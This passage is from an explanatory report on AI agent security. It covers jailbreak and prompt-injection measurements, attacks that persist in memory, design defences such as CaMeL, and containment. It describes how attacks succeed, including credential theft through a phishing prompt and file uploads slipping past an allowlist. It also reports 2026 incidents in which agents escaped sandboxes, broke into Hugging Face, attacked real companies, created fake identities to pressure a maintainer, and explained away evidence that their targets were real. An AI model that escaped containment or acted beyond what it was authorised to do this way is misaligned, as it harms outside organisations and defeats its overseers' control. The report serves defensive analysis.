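Researchers have better figures on persistence for jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. Britain's AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find one. For some kinds of harmful request, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different requests, rose from minutes to several hours. The Institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

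The time it takes to jailbreak a model varies a great deal. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the Institute's team had got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. A speaker in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* said it took from 30 minutes to five hours for different companies' latest models, and about 10 minutes for requests that companies guard against less carefully.

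A 40-fold improvement is substantial and will put off casual users, but several hours is still very little for someone prepared to spend months. The attacker also has to spend those hours only once if the jailbreak keeps working, so it matters how long a jailbreak lasts.

Jailbreaks seem to become less effective over time. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran automated attacks on three Claude models using 7,826 harmful requests. A jailbreak counted only if at least four of five judge models from different companies rated the answer harmful. Well-known templates that disguise every request in the same way worked in 0.17% of nearly 47,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Attacks that rewrote themselves after each refusal succeeded, in their most effective form, on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 5.0% to Fable 5. About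 half of these successes against Fable 5 came at the first step, so further tries brought diminishing returns.

But a new version can also be easier to jailbreak than the one it replaces. The two kinds of attack that Franco used on all three models succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against the newest, Fable 5.1. Most of the increase from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 came from attacks that rephrase a request once and aren't retried. These worked on 0.42% of requests to Fable 5 and 7.63% to Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, so the size of the increase is uncertain, though he thinks the rate did rise. Fable 5.1 improved in some areas, including child safety under the self-rewriting attacks.

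Some injections also work on new versions of a model, though a new version evidently stops many of them. The attacks that Dziemian and colleagues collected succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. Anthropic reports that browser attacks built against Opus 4.7 still succeed against newer models without safeguards.

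There is much less evidence about patches, the smaller fixes that developers make between versions. Measuring their effect would require rerunning the same jailbreaks before and after each fix, and developers seldom publish the details needed to do this. Developers and outsiders may also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after Fable 5's launch and Anthropic denied that it was one.

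The jailbreak figures, both the hours that experts need and Franco's ranking of the models, are weak evidence of how well an agent will handle an injection, such as a malicious email. A person attempting a jailbreak reads each reply and can respond to it, while someone who plants text on a web page may never find out what the agent did. The two kinds of resistance also don't always go together. Fable 5.1 was the easiest of Franco's three models to jailbreak, but had the best result of any model on Gray Swan's injection benchmark in September.

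The difference between fixed and adaptive attacks does carry over. In both fields, models have become good at resisting familiar attacks, but attackers who can revise their attempts still get through. New versions are also unpredictable in both fields. Mythos 5 did poorly in Anthropic's browser test after Mythos Preview had done well, which was the same kind of setback as Fable 5.1's.

### Injections that stay in memory

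The attempts described so far each ended with the session. Many agents, however, save notes in a memory file or database and load them when the next session starts. These notes let an agent remember a user's preferences or a project's conventions, but they can also carry a planted instruction into later sessions.

Suppose a stranger's bug report persuades the agent to save a false note about where the project sends its error logs, rather than asking for the password. Nothing harmful happens that day. The next morning, the agent loads the false note along with its real ones, and the bug report is no longer in view. Ye and colleagues found that models identify the speaker largely by how a text sounds, so the agent may well trust the note, which is in its own words, more than it trusted the stranger.

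An attack can hijack many more sessions if its effects persist. Suppose an agent meets one injection a day for 180 days and has a 0.2% chance of obeying each one. If every session starts afresh, the expected number of hijacked sessions is 0.36. Now suppose the first success leaves a note that takes effect in every later session and that nobody removes. The chance of at least one success is about 30% in both cases, but the expected number of hijacked sessions rises to about 29 because an early success affects all the days that follow.

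That is a worst case, because an agent that loads a suspicious note has a new chance to reject it each day, and a user may notice and delete it. But models don't respond identically every time. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed, and the same randomness could let a note that the agent ignored one day do harm later.

Single-session tests can't measure this risk. In the competition Dziemian and colleagues describe, the agent acted for a single turn. Kurakin and colleagues scored only an agent's next response after it read the injection. In either test, an injected instruction that took effect only the next day would have counted as a failed attack.

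### What a clean result proves

Some tests record no successful attacks. In the test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, for example, every attack on Claude Code in auto mode failed across 72 scenarios with 10 attempts each. The true rate of successful attacks could still be above zero, and statistics can give an upper limit for it.

Suppose that a share q of all scenarios contain a weakness that the test would expose. The chance of picking 72 scenarios at random and finding no weakness is (1 − q)^72. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

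(1 − q)^72 = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/72) ≈ 4.1%

If more than 4.1% of scenarios were weak, a clean result would have been unlikely. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately this threshold.

For the share of scenarios that might be weak, 4% is a safer upper bound than the figure of about 0.4% that comes from using all 720 attempts. The lower figure would be right if each attempt were an independent sample of the situations an agent might meet, but the ten attempts at each scenario share the same task, tools and planted text. If every scenario either always failed or never did, the second to tenth attempts would add no information. The data in the table suggest that failures cluster heavily by scenario but not completely, so the extra attempts do add some information.

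The same reasoning applies to a widely noticed public challenge in which people tried to extract a secret from an Opus 4.6 agent by emailing it (Willison, 2026). Nobody had succeeded after 6,000 attempts, so the upper bound on the success rate per attempt is 0.05%. But the challenge tested only one agent with one set-up, which included explicit rules against following instructions in emails. With a sample of one scenario, the upper bound on the share of weak scenarios is 95%. When the same model operated a graphical interface, 78.6% of attackers succeeded within 200 attempts.

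In coding tests, none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, even with the stronger attacker. But those requests came from at most 40 scenarios, so the upper bound on the attack success rate is still 7% or more. Anthropic's classifiers had also let those requests through, and the attacks among them may have been weaker than the ones sent to Opus 4.8.

Even a correct bound applies only to attackers like those in the test. Kurakin and colleagues first used three weaker Gemini models to attack Gemini 4 Argon, which withstood 150 attempts by each model in every one of 100 scenarios. Such a result gives a bound of 3%. Their strongest attacker then broke 13% of the same scenarios with the same number of attempts. The bound also holds only if the agent behaves in the test as it would in real use, and a model that recognises a test may not.

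### How much testing would be enough?

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of scenarios are weak, testers need about 300 different scenarios without a failure. The number rises proportionally as the limit falls, to about 3,000 for 0.1% and 3 million for one in a million.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) studied this problem in software such as an airliner's flight controls, for which the target was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take about a billion hours without a failure, which is more than 100,000 years. They also showed that a system that has run for some period without failing has only about an even chance of getting through another period of the same length, if there was no strong evidence about its reliability beforehand.

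By that reasoning, six months without a hijacking would justify roughly even odds of another six. An agent's record may deserve less confidence, because Littlewood and Strigini assumed that conditions stay the same, but attackers improve and developers replace their models every few months. Unlike an airliner's software, an agent also has an opponent looking for the exact input that makes it fail.

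Agents do have the advantage of running in large numbers. A developer whose product runs a million sessions a day could record seven million in a week, and few agents need to be as reliable as an airliner. But the value of that record depends on how well the developer can spot failures. Most of the successful attacks in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied left no sign in the agent's final reply, so a user who read only the reply would have seen nothing wrong.

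### Real attackers may not get hundreds of tries

Anthropic's point that repeated attempts raise a real attacker's risk of detection is stronger than it may seem. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability d of getting the attacker noticed and shut out for good. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds, however many months they have, is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

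If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of succeeding and each failure has a 5% chance of being caught, the attacker has a 3.9% chance of succeeding before being caught. Without detection, the attacker would eventually succeed, so even a modest chance of catching each failure protects an agent more than a large cut in the success rate would. If the success rate is 3.1%, as for GPT-5.6 Sol on Gray Swan's benchmark, the same level of detection leaves the attacker a 39% chance. Detection therefore works best with a model that is already hard to fool.

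In the email challenge, for example, Google suspended an account because of the number of incoming emails, without anyone having to understand what the emails said.

Attackers can avoid detection, however, by buying access to the same model, building a copy of the target's likely set-up and practising on it. The target then receives only the final version of the attack. The model's developer might notice the practice, but the target's owner can't. An attacker who doesn't care which agent they hijack can also send one attempt to each of many targets, so that nobody sees a suspicious series. The limit on tries protects best when the attacker wants one particular agent and can't easily guess its set-up.

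It also requires a person or software to watch for failed attacks. If a model ignores a planted instruction and carries on with its task, the attacker can try again unless the attempt is reported. For an agent that runs overnight without monitoring, d is close to zero, and the attacker's chance of success depends on how many times they try.

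## What do fixed limits stop that good judgment cannot, and at what cost?

Good judgment protects an agent only when a harmful action looks wrong in some way. Anthropic's May 2026 account of containment describes two leaks in which very little looked wrong, and Anthropic counts them among the incidents it learned the most from.

### Two leaks that looked like ordinary work

In a phishing exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an Anthropic employee a ready-made prompt and asked the employee to run it. The prompt read like routine instructions for Claude Code, but one step was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee pasted it in. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs of the prompt.

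Claude's defences against manipulation rely heavily on what the user wants, and here the instruction came in the user's own message. Either of two fixed limits would have stopped the leak. A file boundary would have kept Claude from reading the credentials, and a network rule would have blocked the connection to the outside address, no matter who asked for it.

The other leak affected Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work. An outsider reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could get Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's account at Anthropic. Cowork's software could contact only the addresses on an allowlist. Anthropic's own service had to be on that list because Cowork cannot run without it, so the upload passed the address check.

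Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as permission to use every function at that address, though it had previously thought of the allowlist as a list of safe destinations. Cowork needed Anthropic's service to query the model, but the same service accepts file uploads to any customer's account. Many other addresses have the same problem. For example, an agent allowed to contact a code-hosting site to download software may also be able to publish there.

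Blocking the address would have disabled Cowork, so Anthropic instead added a checkpoint on the user's computer that passes only requests carrying the session's own access token. This keeps files from going to anyone else's account. Anthropic could not put the check on its servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer.

Anthropic concludes that the model's defences could not have helped in either case, because there was nothing unusual for them to catch. This is more convincing for the phishing exercise than for Cowork. The Cowork user never asked for the upload. Claude was following instructions hidden in a file, which developers train it not to do, and a more resistant model might have ignored them. Even in the phishing exercise, refusing to send credentials anywhere would have worked, though a network rule is more reliable because it blocks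 the connection regardless of what is being sent.

### What a withheld credential guarantees

As in the login example, a password that never enters the agent's environment cannot leak from it, whatever the cause. This protection holds no matter how often an attacker tries, and it doesn't need retesting when the model changes.

A fixed limit guarantees protection only for what it covers. Cowork leaves the user's passwords in the computer's own password store, outside the virtual machine where Claude's code runs. But the user has to share a folder for Claude to work on, and Claude could still ruin everything in it. Anthropic reduces this risk by letting users share a folder as read-only, or as writable with deletion blocked.

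An agent can also misuse an account without seeing the password. If software outside the sandbox logs in for the agent, the agent can do whatever that login allows. Anthropic therefore gives each Cowork session a token with reduced rights, which it can revoke without affecting the user's own login. The harm the agent can still do depends on which abilities it has at the same time.

### Which abilities are dangerous together

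Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified three abilities that together let an attacker steal data: reading private data, handling untrusted content, and sending information out. The agent in the login example has all three because it can read the settings file, opens a stranger's bug report, and can contact outside addresses. Removing any one of them prevents the theft.

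Willison listed 17 cases in which researchers had shown this kind of theft in real products, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The companies fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by closing the route through which the data left. But users who connect tools from different companies can recreate the combination themselves, and no single company can fix that.

The trifecta concerns stolen data, but an attacker may also want to delete files or move money. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers these cases by widening two of the categories. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

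- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, the agent must be supervised, either by a person or through some other reliable check. Meta's example is an assistant that reads and answers email. Its developer could let it read only messages from trusted senders, keep it away from real private data, or have a person check any draft before it goes to an untrusted recipient. Each choice removes something that people want from an email assistant. An agent can sometimes avoid this loss by working in stages, for example by browsing the web first and then cutting its outside connection before opening internal files.

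Meta intends the rule to apply until research makes it possible to detect and refuse injections reliably, so it accepts that trained resistance could one day make the rule unnecessary. But the rule would probably not have prevented the leak in the phishing exercise. Claude Code could read the credentials and contact outside addresses, but its only input came from an employee. The session therefore had two of the three properties and complied with the rule, unless the company treated text pasted by its own staff as untrustworthy. Meta warns that the rule is not sufficient on its own and that users may confirm a warning without reading it. Claude Code's users developed the same approval fatigue.

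OpenAI recommends designing agents so that manipulation does limited damage even when it succeeds. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie, and no training will enable the worker to spot every lie, so the company's software limits how much each customer can receive. If the limit is $50, a successful lie costs the company at most $50. The agent stays useful and the company accepts some small losses, but this approach works only where software can cap the harm, and it can't cap the harm from a leaked password in the same way.

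### CaMeL on one email task

These rules restrict the agent for a whole session. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that instead restricts what untrusted text can influence, so an agent can read a stranger's email and still act on private data. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the agent between two models, one that plans and never sees untrusted text, and one that reads it but cannot act.

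Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design with a simple example. A user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the most recent email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The planning model receives the request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, has the reading model find Bob's address, and sends the reminder to that address.
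2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program. It fetches the email and tags it with its source and with who may read it. The planning model never sees the contents.
3. The reading model takes the address from the email and returns it. It has no tools, so it can do nothing else.
4. The interpreter gives the address the same tags as the email, because the address came from there.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy that allows email only to trusted recipients. If Bob's address is on the user's list, the reminder goes out. If not, the user has to approve it.

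Suppose a stranger wrote that email and planted an instruction in it to forward the user's whole inbox. The planning model finished the plan before anyone opened the email, and the plan contains no forwarding step. The instruction can't add one, however persuasive it is, so this protection doesn't depend on how well either model resists manipulation.

The stranger could instead supply a false address for Bob. Willison's original proposal would have sent the reminder to that address, a flaw he credits Debenedetti and colleagues with finding. In CaMeL, tags mark the address as coming from an untrusted email, so the interpreter stops and asks the user. The outcome then depends on whether the user looks closely at the address.

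### What CaMeL leaves open

Fixing the plan in advance stops many attacks, but not those that misuse a step the user needs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) examined 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack. In 97, the attacker needed an action that would never appear in the plan for the user's task. In the other 47, the plan already included an action that could do the damage, such as a payment, so only the policies on data could stop the attack.

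Some attacks get past data policies too. If a user asks the agent to read a bill and pay it, an attacker who replaces the bill can choose who gets the money. The policy allows the payment because the agent is doing what the user asked, with payment details from the file the user named. A policy could forbid all payments based on files, but then the agent could not pay real bills either. Garby and colleagues found that several independent designs failed to stop much the same few attacks in tests. To block fake bills and still pay real ones, someone has to judge whether each bill is genuine.

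Designs like CaMeL also assume that the user is trustworthy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) excludes direct injections from its scope. Given the prompt from the phishing exercise, the planning model would probably have planned to send out the credentials. A policy on where credentials may go could still have blocked them from being sent, if someone had written one.

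The guarantee can also fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026) built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, to summarise job applications and send the summary to a colleague. A planted instruction still made the system send the applicants' data to an outside address. Each agent treats the agent that calls it as its user, so text that one agent handled as untrusted data reached another as an instruction. The researchers closed this gap by making agents pass instructions and data through separate channels. In their tests on five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the separate channels.

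CaMeL's software can also have ordinary bugs. Garby and colleagues found two places where it loses track of private data, one in the interpreter and one in the code around it. CaMeL's designers have not mathematically proved that its tracking is complete and leave that to future work. Garby and colleagues built an alternative whose tracking comes with a computer-checked proof.

### How many tasks CaMeL loses

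Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces agents' performance vary widely. Kolluri and colleagues estimate that designs like CaMeL lower it by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks. Other researchers have since run CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares it with a rival design, and *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to agents that operate a graphical interface.

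| Study | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | 112 industrial maintenance tasks, five models, no data policies | Success rate 21.6 percentage points lower on average, 13.4 lower for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 |
| Garby and colleagues | 16 banking tasks, three runs each, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% completed without data policies, 37.5% with them |
| *SecureClaw* | 97 AgentDojo tasks | 29.9% completed with CaMeL, 60.8% with SecureClaw |
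| Foerster and colleagues | 109 screen-based tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without CaMeL | 28% completed on the first attempt, 57% within five attempts |

The teams' interests may explain some of the variation. The team that reported the smallest loss includes one of CaMeL's designers, while the banking and SecureClaw results come from teams with competing designs. SecureClaw's team also had to adapt CaMeL's software for its test. The banking test is small, so the 95% confidence interval for CaMeL with policies is wide, from about 11% to 64%, though a second model completed exactly the same share.

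Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. When a result showed that the task needed another step, an ordinary agent could add it, but CaMeL could not. In some runs, an agent that couldn't find data for the requested machine or period returned data for a similar one. The protection against manipulation kept this reply from the planning model of the agent in charge, which made the mistake harder to notice, and the agent carried on with the wrong data.

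Adding data policies blocks more useful work, because many tasks require data flows that a strict policy forbids. For instance, three of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and then act on its contents.

The losses would probably be greater for a coding agent, which learns what to do next mainly from files and error messages. It can hardly plan how to fix a login bug without seeing the bug report or the code, whereas an agent setting a meeting reminder can plan the task before it sees the email. AgentDojo covers office work, messaging, banking and travel, so its results don't measure the losses for coding agents.

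Screens cause a similar difficulty. The planning model has to prepare for every window or pop-up that might appear, so the average plan in the test by Foerster and colleagues ran to 213 lines of code, compared with 52 for AgentDojo tasks. Data policies are also hard to write, because the same click might close a notice or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen. An attacker can't add a step to the plan but can sometimes steer the agent to the wrong step by changing what appears on the screen. The extra checks the researchers tried did not reliably prevent this.

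CaMeL also uses more computing. In a test with GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task used 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output text. On the screen-based tasks, the total was 1.9 times that of the unprotected agent.

More capable models lose fewer tasks under CaMeL, but they also benefit less from it in tests with fixed attacks. Without CaMeL, none of the attacks that Peters-Gill and colleagues used succeeded against GPT-5.5, and 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5. Against those attacks, giving up 13 points of task success for CaMeL's protection looks like a poor trade. But the researchers warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the benchmark's attacks and that stronger adaptive attacks might succeed, as Gray Swan's did against Opus 5. CaMeL's protection against added steps doesn't weaken as attackers improve, so it is most useful to someone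 who expects a determined attacker.

### Designs that lose fewer tasks

Newer designs try to keep firm limits while allowing more legitimate work. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori, whose plan can declare specific untrusted data trustworthy, but only before the agent reads it, so the data can't influence that decision. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks with its policies on, twice CaMeL's share. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs, both on a task that involved making a payment based on a file. Removing the ability to declare data trustworthy blocked that attack, but reduced the share of tasks completed with another model from 75% to 62.5%.

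Another approach is to isolate the reading of untrusted text. Under strict tracking, once an agent has read such text, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted and stays restricted. In *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), a temporary copy of the agent reads the text and returns only an answer in a fixed form, such as a choice from a list, so the original agent keeps its permissions. A hijacked copy could still pick the wrong item, but it couldn't pass on an instruction. The design completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

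*Kairos* (2026) describes a design that checks an agent's effects where they leave the system and holds some back. With one open model, the protected agent completed 84.6% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with 87.0% for the unprotected agent. On a harder set of open-ended tasks, the design cut the attack success rate from 37.8% to 1.7%, but it also cut the share of tasks completed during an attack from 55.5% to 37.1%.

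These designs give up some certainty, or some of their usefulness under attack, but they lose far fewer tasks than CaMeL did in similar tests. A cruder limit can lose more tasks. *The Same Zero* (2026) reports that a filter restricting which tools a banking agent could use cut the success rate of attacks from 4.3% to zero, but also cut task completion from 86.6% to 25.0%. Another defence in the same test let 0.5% of attacks through and kept completion at 79.7%. Whether stopping that last 0.5% justifies losing more than half of the tasks depends on how much money the agent can move.

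Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, argue that such comparisons leave out the main benefit, which is that an agent with firm limits can act alone where a cautious company would otherwise require a person's approval. They measured the share of AgentDojo tasks each agent could finish without a person's approval. An ordinary agent that must ask before each consequential action finished 24.3%. Tracking where data came from raised this to 35.5%. Their own agent, Prudentia, which knows the policies and plans its actions around them, finished 59.1%.

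Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a piece of data instead of each action based on it. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of answering ten requests. This takes less of the user's attention, but a user who overlooks a malicious item in the list approves that too.

This is a good argument for containment, because it means a firm limit can give an agent more freedom. Anthropic's ready-made container for Claude Code serves the same purpose by letting the agent run unattended. But the comparison assumes that the alternative is asking the user to approve every consequential action. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier already makes most of those decisions, so stricter data tracking would save users fewer interruptions than the comparison suggests. Its main benefit would be greater certainty.

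### How Anthropic contains three products

Anthropic uses a different kind of containment for each of its main products, depending on what the agent needs and how well its users can supervise it.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where code runs | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | The user's computer, with an optional sandbox | A virtual machine on the user's computer |
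| What the agent can change | Files in that session | The project folder, when the sandbox is on | Folders the user has shared |
| What users must judge | Nothing | Shell commands that need approval | Which folders to share |
| Main cost | No access to the user's own files and no lasting workspace | Relies on users who understand commands | Slower to start and harder to monitor |

The claude.ai container is the safest for users because nothing runs on their computers, but it also limits Claude the most. Claude Code needs the user's files and tools. Many Cowork users, unlike Claude Code users, are office workers who can't read a shell command, so Anthropic gave them a boundary that doesn't depend on their decisions.

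The sandbox and the virtual machine also differ in whether any component can make exceptions. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides whether to run each command inside it, so a persuasive injection or a careless approval can lead to a command running outside. In Cowork's original design, no component was allowed to make an exception.

Anthropic later loosened that design. The whole agent originally ran inside the virtual machine, and if the machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic moved the part that communicates with the model outside so that Claude can still respond and help fix the problem, but code that Claude writes still runs inside. Anthropic also moved out locally installed connectors, which link Claude to other programs, partly because some of them need to reach other software on the computer. It now treats them like any other program a user might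 install, and administrators decide which ones to allow.

### Upkeep and lost visibility

Someone has to write fixed rules and keep them up to date. *SPA* (2026) points out that CaMeL's guarantee depends on correct and complete policies for each tool. *The Same Zero* reports a gap in its own defence, which checked each message's recipient in fields with names such as "recipient" and "to". AgentDojo's email tool used "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", which were not on the list. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies, because he finds them hard himself.

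The containment software needs maintenance too. In Anthropic's experience, the failures were in the parts it built itself, not in the mature components. In the Cowork leak, the virtual machine worked as intended, and the weak point was Anthropic's software for checking addresses. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a downloaded project could run code before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now waits for the answer before it reads the project's settings.

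Customers often can't check how well a limit works. Willison, commenting on Anthropic's account, complained that companies rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust those sandboxes. He praised Anthropic for documenting its own thoroughly.

Strong isolation can also make attacks harder for security teams to detect. Many companies monitor employees' computers for suspicious activity, but their software can detect only that Cowork's virtual machine is running, not what happens inside it. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. This matters most when an attacker keeps trying, because the security team may not see the failed attempts in time.

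## Do fixed limits hold against a capable agent?

A sandbox is software, and software has flaws that its makers don't know about. An ordinary program hits such a flaw only by accident, but a capable agent that can't finish its task may search for one, in thousands of sessions at once. Most agents also need some outside connection, if only to install software, so nobody can seal their sandboxes completely. These weaknesses are the best argument against relying on containment alone. Three sets of incidents in 2026 seem to support this argument, but they had different causes, and agents broke through a working barrier in only one of them.

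### Agents that broke out at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. For the test, it had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents' only network connection was an internal service for installing software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test, and broke into its production systems to get them. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

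OpenAI had already tried to repair the barrier. According to its technical report, agents had gained administrator rights over the same package service by early July and used it so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI took the compromised copy offline, blocked the weak points it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents began getting out through a different flaw. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

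These agents had instructions to hack, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an agent fixing a login bug would attack its own sandbox. But agents also attacked their sandboxes outside hacking tests. In May, during training, an agent needed files from the internet for a spreadsheet task but had no internet access. It tried to break out through the package service and failed, but by 26 May other agents had succeeded.

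Tasks that agents cannot solve seem to be a large part of the cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved. Agents in separate runs had begun leaving notes for one another on the package service, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. A sandbox can create the same pressure in everyday work by blocking something the task requires.

OpenAI had other protections besides the sandbox, including monitoring software. The software raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that they didn't need to stop the test. OpenAI concluded that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust, and that companies need several independent controls. It moved its research workloads into small virtual machines and removed the package service from that environment, accepting slower research while it fixed the flaws.

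### An open connection at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents among 141,006 runs. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth and reported that a wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

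In all four incidents, a Claude model gained access to the systems of real organisations, but it didn't have to break out of anything. A configuration mistake had left an outside partner's test environments connected to the internet, while the prompts told Claude that it had no internet access. The models responded differently to what they found:

- Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company, which shared a name with the fictional one in the exercise. It assumed that the exercise allowed the attack and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data.
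- Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, where 15 outside systems installed it. It then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it realised that the target was real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in that session, it usually continued, so the stop may have been luck.

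The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has studied it in less depth.

A missing limit can also go unnoticed for months. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not detected the activity either.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors searched recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking through the company's sandbox software to reach outside resources. Some models exploited configuration mistakes, but they didn't compromise any outside system. These mistakes were a more common problem than flaws in the software itself.

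### Internet access by design in Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access on purpose, partly so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models in July 2026. In ten runs, agents took action against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Mythos 5 agents did this in nine of 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol agents in one of 35.

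In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented it.

No agent tried to break out of AISI's sandbox. AISI had not told the agents to stay off the public internet or leave real people alone, because it did not think models with safety training needed such instructions. Some prompts also contained mistakes that made the challenge look impossible to solve within its limits. But Mythos 5 misbehaved in some runs even when it had what it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

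| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended internet access | None, apart from installing packages | None | Open |
| How agents reached the internet | Through unknown software flaws | Through a connection left open by mistake | With permission |
| Most serious result | Break-in at Hugging Face | Access to real organisations' systems and data | Attempted attack on a public software project |
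| Most direct remedy | More barriers that don't share a weak point | Checking the connection before each test | Narrower network rules and live monitoring |

Only OpenAI's case is evidence that capable agents can defeat a barrier that people had set up as intended and believed was working. At Anthropic, a correctly configured network rule would probably have prevented all four incidents. AISI's agents had no barrier to defeat, so its case is evidence about the judgment of models with open access. AISI (2026) still concludes that test environments must prevent harm even if models don't behave as expected.

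### How Mythos 5 explained the evidence away

Once an agent is outside its containment, its own judgment may be all that prevents harm. Anthropic at first saw its July incidents mainly as an operational failure, because the models had described the real internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. It later withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

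Experiments on Mythos 5 changed Anthropic's view. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified only about 1% as signs of the real internet.

The researchers then reran the model from just before it committed to publishing the malicious software, with more obvious signs that the network was real. The share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns, the same as before. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that the target was a live machine on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the software in 22% of reruns.

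Anthropic identifies two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence in whichever way let it continue, and was willing to risk harm to finish a narrow task. Better information about its situation would not have stopped it unless that information was impossible to explain away.

### Sandboxes with deliberate holes

The incidents involved few sessions, mostly hacking exercises. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) instead gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful placed outside. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* ("Anthropic launches the Siren honeypot system") that the tests used 26 kinds of weakened sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, with files, credentials or a simulated internet service as bait. Some instructions stressed urgency or asked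 the agent to search for something, but none asked it to leave the sandbox or allowed it to use what was outside. A second, stronger sandbox surrounded each test.

The researchers distinguished between reaching outside the sandbox, using what was there, and using it without reasonable authorisation. They counted the last as misaligned. In the login example, suppose the agent needs a database password and a fault in the sandbox exposes another project's settings file. Opening that file would be reaching outside, and logging in to the other project's database with a password from the file would be use without reasonable authorisation.

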